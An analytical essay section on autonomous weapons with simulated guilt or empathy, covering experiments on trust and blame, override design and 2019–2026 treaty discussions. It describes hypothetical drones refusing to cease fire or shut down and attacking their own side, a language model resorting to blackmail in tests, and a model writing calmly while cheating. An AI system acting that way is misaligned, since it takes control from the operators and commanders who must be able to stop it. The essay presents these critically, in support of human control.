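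If soldiers already mourn machines that nobody designed to be lovable, a display of emotion might make them more protective. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, showed 1,163 Americans descriptions of pairs of artificial beings and asked which one it would be more wrong to harm. The beings varied in 11 features, and each made participants more likely to judge harming a being worse. The strongest effects came from a human-like body and from the social traits of expressing emotions, recognising emotions, cooperating with people and acting on moral judgements.

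Apart from the body, that description closely fits a weapon designed to imitate empathy and guilt. But participants had to pick one of each pair, so the results show which beings they would harm last, not whether they would refuse to harm any. They were also judging a table of features, with nobody's life at stake. For a drone that the army expects to lose, leaving out displays that invite affection is the sensible precaution.

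### Trusting a machine that looks sorry

Computer scientists Celso de Melo, Jonathan Gratch and their colleagues have spent years testing whether a display of regret makes people cooperate with a machine. Much of the work comes from the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, which the US Army set up in 1999. None of the experiments described here involved a weapon.

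Participants usually play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a virtual human, an animated character on a screen. In a typical experiment, one version of the character looks happy when both players cooperate and regretful after exploiting the participant. Another looks happy after exploiting the participant and regretful when both players cooperate. People cooperate more with the first character, even when the two characters make the same moves. Part of the difference may come from the second character's gloating, which makes the first seem more trustworthy by comparison.

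In *Expression of Moral Emotions in Cooperating Agents*, people cooperated more with a virtual human that showed moral emotions, and they also found it more human-like. Emotional displays that increase cooperation may therefore also make it less clear to people that they are dealing with a machine.

Emotional displays don't always change how people behave. *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* (2020) compared a generous strategy with an extortionate one, which is designed to come out ahead of the other player. The character's expressions changed how much people cooperated with the generous strategy but had no effect with the extortionate one, apparently because participants didn't believe that a player who kept taking advantage of them was sorry. An operator whose drone keeps making obvious mistakes would probably also stop caring about its expressions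 of regret.

A drone with a good record is the greater danger. In *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations* (2021), a player with a good reputation who defected could keep it by showing a cooperative emotion. A player with a bad reputation had to both act generously and show the right emotion to regain a good one.

It makes sense to trust people who show remorse, because a decent person who is sorry for a mistake probably won't repeat it, but a drone's message of regret is no evidence that it won't repeat its mistake. Suppose a patrol drone has flown fifty missions without error when it kills a cyclist, then sends its operator a message expressing remorse. The message could persuade her to keep the drone flying when she should ground it until somebody has found the fault. She could also make the opposite mistake and keep distrusting a drone that never apologized, even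 after engineers have repaired the fault.

In two experiments by de Melo, Gratch and their colleagues, a character's emotional displays had a significant effect on people who believed that a human controlled it, but not on people who believed that a computer did. Other experiments in the series found effects with computer-controlled characters too. An operator knows that her drone runs on software, so its displays of regret would probably affect her less than a colleague's would.

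Cooperation in a game is also only a rough measure of trust in a weapon. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (2019), participants played 20 rounds for points that became tickets in a $30 lottery. They were judging whether a partner would share, while a drone operator mostly needs to know whether the software can tell a truck from an ambulance. A trustworthy face is not evidence of that ability, but people may not separate trust in a machine's intentions from trust in its abilities.

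### Who gets the blame

If a machine can take the blame for a death, the people who sent it have less reason to be careful. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave each of 513 Americans one version of a story in which Jarvis spreads a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Across the versions, Jarvis was a man, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't, and either many people fell ill or rain diluted the chemical and nobody did.

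What Jarvis knew affected people's judgments far more than whether Jarvis was a robot or a man. People were about as willing to say that the robot knew it would pollute the water as to say this of the man. They could instead choose the more cautious phrase "had information", but they didn't prefer it for the robot.

But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the man or the company. They also blamed it less than when nobody was hurt, though the evidence for this is weaker. Stuart and Kneer think serious harm may make people look for a human who is really responsible, whereas a near miss doesn't. If they are right, a machine is unlikely to draw much blame away from humans when somebody has died, which is reassuring for human control.

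Stuart and Kneer point out that a robot that gets less criticism the more harm it does could learn to take bigger risks. This is a problem for the idea of teaching robots through blame. Machine guilt of the kind proposed in The Gradient would have the same weakness, because people's blame triggers it.

In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle gave 199 participants a story in which a runaway train is about to kill four miners. A repairman or a repair robot can divert the train so that it hits one other miner instead and slows down. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave an average blame rating of 42 to an agent that diverted the train and 22 to one that did nothing. Whether the agent was a man or a robot made no significant difference.

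An earlier version of the experiment had different results. People gave the man 60 points of blame for acting and 12 for doing nothing, and gave the robot 40 and 29. The newer story differed in several ways. It made the single miner's death clearly the means of stopping the train, and its wording put more stress on the lives saved. Scheutz and Malle acknowledge they can't yet tell which change mattered. Small changes in a story can therefore shift how much blame people assign to robots.

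Neither experiment tested whether people blame a commander less when they can blame the machine, which is the most important question for a weapon. The robot in the mine had no operator, and although Jarvis worked for a farming company, the researchers didn't ask how much blame the company deserved. Arkin did ask survey respondents about several parties, and they blamed robots the least. The robots in these stories also showed no emotion, so the experiments can't show whether an apology would draw blame toward the robot or away from it.

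A better test, which would be easy to run, would ask participants to read about a drone strike that kills a civilian and then divide the blame among the drone, its operator, its commander and the manufacturer. The drone's report would give either the facts alone, the facts with a reading of its guilt variable, or the facts with an apology. If the commander received less blame when the drone apologized, an army could reduce its own share of the blame by changing the report's wording. That would add a practical concern to Sparrow's worry that nobody answers for a machine's crimes.

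### When the machine refuses an order

An internal variable can weaken human control even when the machine displays no emotion. Arkin and Ulam's adaptor, for example, makes the machine refuse human commands once its guilt value passes a maximum.

How serious this is depends on what the machine does next. If a drone declines to fire and flies home, the army has lost some of its ability to direct it, but people can still stop it. Ignoring an order to cease fire is much worse, because then people can no longer stop the drone. Imitated emotion could cause either. For example, a drone whose empathy is tuned to the soldiers it protects might detect that they are terrified and keep shooting after their officer has seen that the men on the opposite roof are surrendering.

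Compassion can also lead a drone to do more than refuse. If a drone declines to bomb a house, the network may pass the target to another drone, as Graves passed his rifle to his sergeant. A drone that aimed to save the family inside would then have a reason to warn them, jam the second drone or shoot it down. A human soldier who did that might be a hero, but the drone might be wrong about the house, and no army could safely use a weapon that decided for itself when to attack its own side.

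The language model in Sofroniew and colleagues' tests sometimes resorted to blackmail. The adaptor can't go that far because it can only remove options, so in this respect a crude imitation of guilt is safer than a good one. A language model with access to many tools is harder to confine.

These cases call for different rules about who can overrule the machine.

| What the machine does | Who should be able to overrule it |
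|---|---|
| Objects to an attack, but obeys if the operator insists | The operator |
| Refuses to fire and reports why | Two people, at least one from outside the unit, or nobody |
| Refuses to cease fire, return or shut down | Any one authorised person, at once, through a switch that the software can't block |
| Attacks a target other than the one it was given | Nobody should need to, because it shouldn't be able to fire at a new target without human approval |

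Arkin's two-person override is similar to the second rule, but it doesn't require anyone from outside the unit.

Refusing to fire can also cause deaths. For example, a defensive gun that has reached its guilt limit would let a missile hit a field hospital. Ordinary people seem to accept that doing nothing can be wrong. In the earlier mine experiment, 30% of participants thought it was wrong for the robot to let the four miners die, while only 13% thought it was wrong for it to act. Finding two people to sign an override takes longer than a missile takes to arrive, so a guilt limit is a bad fit for weapons that intercept missiles and have few people in their line of fire.

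Soldiers in a battalion may disagree about whether to obey an order, but drones that share software may all disarm within a second of each other if they have the same limit and receive the same report of civilian deaths. That would be a powerful check on a massacre, but disastrous during a lawful defence. Whoever controls the software could also remove the check. A government that meant to kill civilians could raise the limit with an update the night before, which it can't do with soldiers.

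So the authority to change the limit matters as much as the authority to override it. If the commander who gives the orders can also edit the variable, the commander can choose whether to accept the drone's refusal.

### A worried voice or a plain warning

One argument for letting a machine sound worried is that people read emotion quickly and without training. The prisoner's dilemma experiments show that they look for it when unsure what another player will do. An operator watching several video feeds may overlook a confidence score in the corner of one, but she would be less likely to miss a voice that suddenly sounded alarmed.

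The switch-off experiment gives this some support, because people took longest to switch off a robot that had been businesslike and then became emotional. Such a delay is bad when it keeps people from switching off a machine they should, but it could be good when the machine has just detected a child near the target. It would work only if the emotional displays were rare, since operators learn to ignore frequent alarms.

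An operator can check "Possible child, 12 metres left of the truck, 60% confidence" against the video, whereas "I'm worried about this one" doesn't identify what she should look at. A plain message can also come with a sound. In Briggs and colleagues' *When Robots Object*, the laptop beeped whenever the robot had a message for participants, so that they would look at the screen.

Of the experiments here, that one also comes closest to comparing the two kinds of signal, but the comparison is imperfect because the robot that communicated in writing still knelt with its head in its hands and displayed a crying face made of punctuation marks. The participants' explanations are more informative than the counts. Of the six people in the spoken version who explained why they had left a tower standing, four mentioned the robot's emotional display. In the written version, ten of the eleven who gave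 a reason mentioned the robot's reluctance. People seem able to take a machine's objection seriously when the objection itself is mainly what they notice.

An emotional signal is also useful only if it tracks the system's actual state. Engineers could make a drone's voice grow tenser as its uncertainty about a target rises, so that the tone carries the same information as a number. A language model's tone may have no such link, since a model can write calmly while it cheats. An operator who had learned to listen for worry could then approve a strike because the system sounded calm.

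Researchers could settle much of this in a drone simulator. They would plant mistakes in the software's target identifications and warn some operators with a plain message, others with the same message and an alarm tone, and the rest with the same message in a worried voice. They would then count how many mistaken strikes and how many justified ones each group stopped. At the end, they should also order each operator to shut the drone down and time how long it takes, because an hour of listening to a worried voice might make people reluctant to switch the drone off.

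## What states and treaty bodies say about human-like weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years and have argued almost entirely about control. Their texts contain very little about emotion. In one sentence from 2019, they advise against treating these weapons as human. A much older clause protects people under "the principles of humanity", but neither passage was written with guilt-simulating software in mind.

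### Eleven principles and a warning about language

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. It restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, one of which banned blinding lasers in 1995. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the treaty since 2017. In 2019, the members adopted the group's eleven guiding principles.

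Most of the principles concern law and responsibility. International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, applies fully to these weapons. People remain responsible for decisions to use them, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Armies must operate them within a human chain of command, and states must check whether each new weapon would be lawful.

Principle (i), the one about human-like weapons, is that anyone "crafting potential policy measures" should not anthropomorphise the technology. This is advice to diplomats about how to think and write, and it does not cover whether engineers may design weapons that imitate emotion.

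The *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) give two reasons not to think of machines as people. People who do so tend to misjudge what a machine can do. They may also forget that the laws of war bind states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines. In the American view, a "smart" weapon cannot break the law any more than a "dumb" one can, and nobody escapes responsibility by using it.

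Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons policy, reads the principle in much the same way. In its *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), it expects the principle to add little, because people usually anthropomorphise weapons by accident, but calls it "probably a useful reminder". Its example is the complaint that machines will struggle to comply with the law because they can't judge proportionality, which was always the commander's job. Article 36 also notes that the principles are guidance for making policy, not policy measures themselves.

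A later proposal by six governments supports this reading. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed good practices for armies in *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022). They cited five of the eleven principles as the basis for particular practices, such as legal review and protection against hacking. They repeated principle (i) in the preamble but drew no practice from it. If they had thought it restricted design, they would probably have said so in this document.

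The American reasons still apply to a label such as "guilt: 0.7" on an operator's screen. A government that took principle (i) seriously would have good reason to choose a plainer label, though the principle doesn't require this.

Principle (h) offers more support for guilt software. Under it, states should consider how new technology could help them uphold the law, and the United States suggests technologies such as munitions that deactivate themselves. A variable that disarms a drone after unexpected deaths would fit that list. The organization Article 36 objects that commanders can already comply with the law, since they can always decide not to attack. This objection is good when the harm is deliberate, but weaker when a commander has made an honest mistake about who is in a truck.

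### The principles of humanity

In 1899 the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed a clause to break a deadlock at a peace conference in The Hague, where states disagreed about how much authority an occupying army should have over local people. Under the modern version of the Martens clause, people in situations that no treaty covers remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause appears in Additional Protocol I and in the preamble to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

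Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that autonomous weapons would fall foul of the clause because they lack compassion:

1. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the Martens clause applies to them.
2. The principles of humanity require people to treat one another humanely.
3. Treating someone humanely takes compassion, as well as legal and ethical judgement.
4. Compassion takes empathy, which people have because they know what suffering is.
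5. A machine cannot suffer, so it cannot feel compassion or treat anyone humanely.

Giving a machine a guilt variable or having it apologize could not answer this argument, because the argument is that the emotion must be felt. Human Rights Watch says a machine could not experience emotions, however sophisticated it was.

The third step is the weakest. A soldier who gives a prisoner water only because his sergeant ordered him to has still treated the prisoner humanely. Compassion may make humane treatment more likely, though the evidence from soldiers is mixed. Even if it does, that doesn't make compassion a legal requirement.

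The argument also assumes that the weapon itself owes people humane treatment, which is the mistake principle (i) warns against. Article 36 had noticed some opponents of autonomous weapons making this mistake. Human Rights Watch could avoid it by saying that the duty falls on the commander, who can't show compassion to people she doesn't know her weapon will find. This is a better argument, but it is about control, so it would apply equally to a drone that imitated compassion perfectly and to one that didn't imitate it at all.

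Lawyers also disagree about what the clause does. On the narrowest view, it means only that an act isn't lawful just because no treaty forbids it. Others think it is a source of law in its own right, so that a weapon contrary to the principles of humanity is already illegal. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, using the clause to interpret other rules when their meaning is in doubt.

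The clause has helped people argue for new treaties. Campaigners against blinding lasers appealed to humanity and public conscience in the 1990s, and states then agreed to a ban. Human Rights Watch hopes for the same result with autonomous weapons, and cites a 2013 survey in which 55% of Americans opposed the trend towards using them. Opposition to the weapons in general doesn't show what people would think of one that imitated guilt, which some might find less objectionable and others more.

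### The Red Cross case for limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, reaches strict conclusions without relying on compassion. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) deliberately sets aside ethics and the Martens clause and argues from the ordinary rules for attacks. It recommends a treaty that would:

- ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
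- ban autonomous weapons that target people directly;
- allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

The ICRC also wants limits on how long the weapons operate, how large an area they cover and how many times they strike. It wants armies to use them only where there are no civilians.

Its reasoning starts from the fact that someone who activates an autonomous weapon can't tell exactly what will trigger it, or when. The user must therefore be satisfied beforehand that every strike it might make would be lawful. This is hard enough with vehicles. A truck that an army has borrowed to move troops is a lawful target only while the army is using it, and a weapon programmed to attack such trucks may hit similar ones full of fleeing civilians.

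The ICRC thinks it is nearly impossible for an autonomous weapon to tell which people it may lawfully attack. A soldier can become a protected person within seconds by being wounded or surrendering. States don't even agree on what a white flag means. France and Belgium treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a man putting down his rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it and fire.

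Better cognitive empathy could help a weapon with these cases. The ICRC says only humans can reliably judge them, but this is partly a claim about technology and may become less true as AI improves. Its legal point would still hold, because the law requires a person to assess the attack, and with an autonomous weapon that assessment has to happen before activation.

The patrol drone in the earlier example would probably fail the ICRC's test because it hunts trucks on a road that civilians also use, and a guilt variable doesn't change that. If the variable follows a fixed formula and can only take weapons away, it at least creates no new strikes for the commander to assess. A drone that learned guilt during its mission would be much harder to accept, because the ICRC is especially concerned about machine learning that changes a weapon's behaviour after an attack has begun.

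The ICRC's public appeals in late 2026 were also about control. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, it urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Six days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control". On 3 December the Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. (The ICRC runs the blog but also publishes outside contributors there.)

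### The American directive

The United States has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must approve some kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before the military fields them.

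The directive has no rule for or against imitated emotion, but parts of it resemble what guilt software is meant to do. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended must stop or ask an operator before continuing. The adaptor also stops a drone, but only after unexpected harm occurs, while the directive's rule applies as soon as the weapon can't stay within its limits.

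The directive is stricter about what operators see. The United States says a weapon's interface should be easy for trained operators to understand, give them traceable feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A guilt reading could meet this standard if operators knew what raised it and what it disabled, but a worried voice probably couldn't.

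### The review conference of November 2026

In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly asked members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish a set of elements for an instrument on autonomous weapons, "with a view to future negotiations". The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told a UN meeting. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement among 128 countries as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

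The countries agreed more on the wording than on its meaning. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. Greece preferred the original wording of one paragraph, but told the UN meeting that it could accept "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercised the control.

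Delegations also argued about whether weapons had to be "predictable" and "explainable". One told a UN session that it would accept the words with a qualifier such as "adequately". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) had objected in January when an earlier draft dropped both words. The dispute matters more for weapons that use language models than for Arkin and Ulam's formula, which anyone can check with a calculator.

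By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. At the November conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site Jurist. Both counts come from a campaign group, and being open to negotiating is a weak commitment. Most of the governments taking part thought the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol.

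The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers the technology. Under the consensus rule, their opposition was enough to prevent treaty negotiations.

The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and states will decide only afterward whether it is legally binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

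### What a weapon with a guilt variable would still have to satisfy

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's 18 December draft, contains no rule about emotions, human-like voices or human-like appearance. It repeats the Martens clause but doesn't interpret it as requiring compassion. It also calls for "due regard for ethical considerations" as part of operating the weapons under a human chain of command.

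A weapon with a guilt variable would therefore have to meet the same requirements as any other autonomous weapon. The table shows how much the variable would help it meet some of them.

| Requirement in the December 2025 draft | What a guilt variable would contribute |
|---|---|
| Attacks must distinguish civilians from lawful targets and must not cause them excessive harm | Nothing before the first strike, though it might limit later harm |
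| The people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects | Little, though engineers can at least test a fixed formula |
| Operators have an understandable interface | Nothing, and a label such as "guilt" could confuse them |
| States take steps against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily | Nothing, and an apology might make the bias worse |
| States review changes that significantly affect targeting | Nothing, and raising the guilt limit could itself call for a review |
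| People remain responsible and accountable | Nothing directly, though its log could help investigators |

The United States holds that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction isn't in itself a violation of the laws of war. Arkin and Ulam's variable responds mainly to unexpected harm, so investigators couldn't tell from its logged value alone whether anyone had committed a crime.

The draft also asks states to ensure that a weapon can't "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention. This could conflict with guilt software, because the clause doesn't distinguish changes that restrict a weapon from changes that loosen its limits. An army could reply that people had set the guilt formula before launch, so the drone was following its parameters when it stopped using its bombs. That seems right for a fixed formula, but not for a machine that revises its definition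 of wrongdoing whenever someone reprimands it. The word "significantly" also allows a weapon to make small changes by itself.

The clause most favourable to guilt software is also the riskiest. Under it, states should ensure that weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" have a mechanism for destroying, deactivating or neutralising themselves. The adaptor is arguably a self-deactivation mechanism, so a government could offer it instead of an off switch. But a guilt variable would not stop a drone that was causing the harm its users had planned, or one whose victims nobody had found.

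Replacing "and/or" with "and" would close this gap, but it might also rule out any drone that can lose its radio link, since nobody can switch it off while the link is down. A more practical rule would require an off switch that works whenever the link is up, and an automatic shutdown if the link stays down longer than a set time, regardless of the guilt variable's value.
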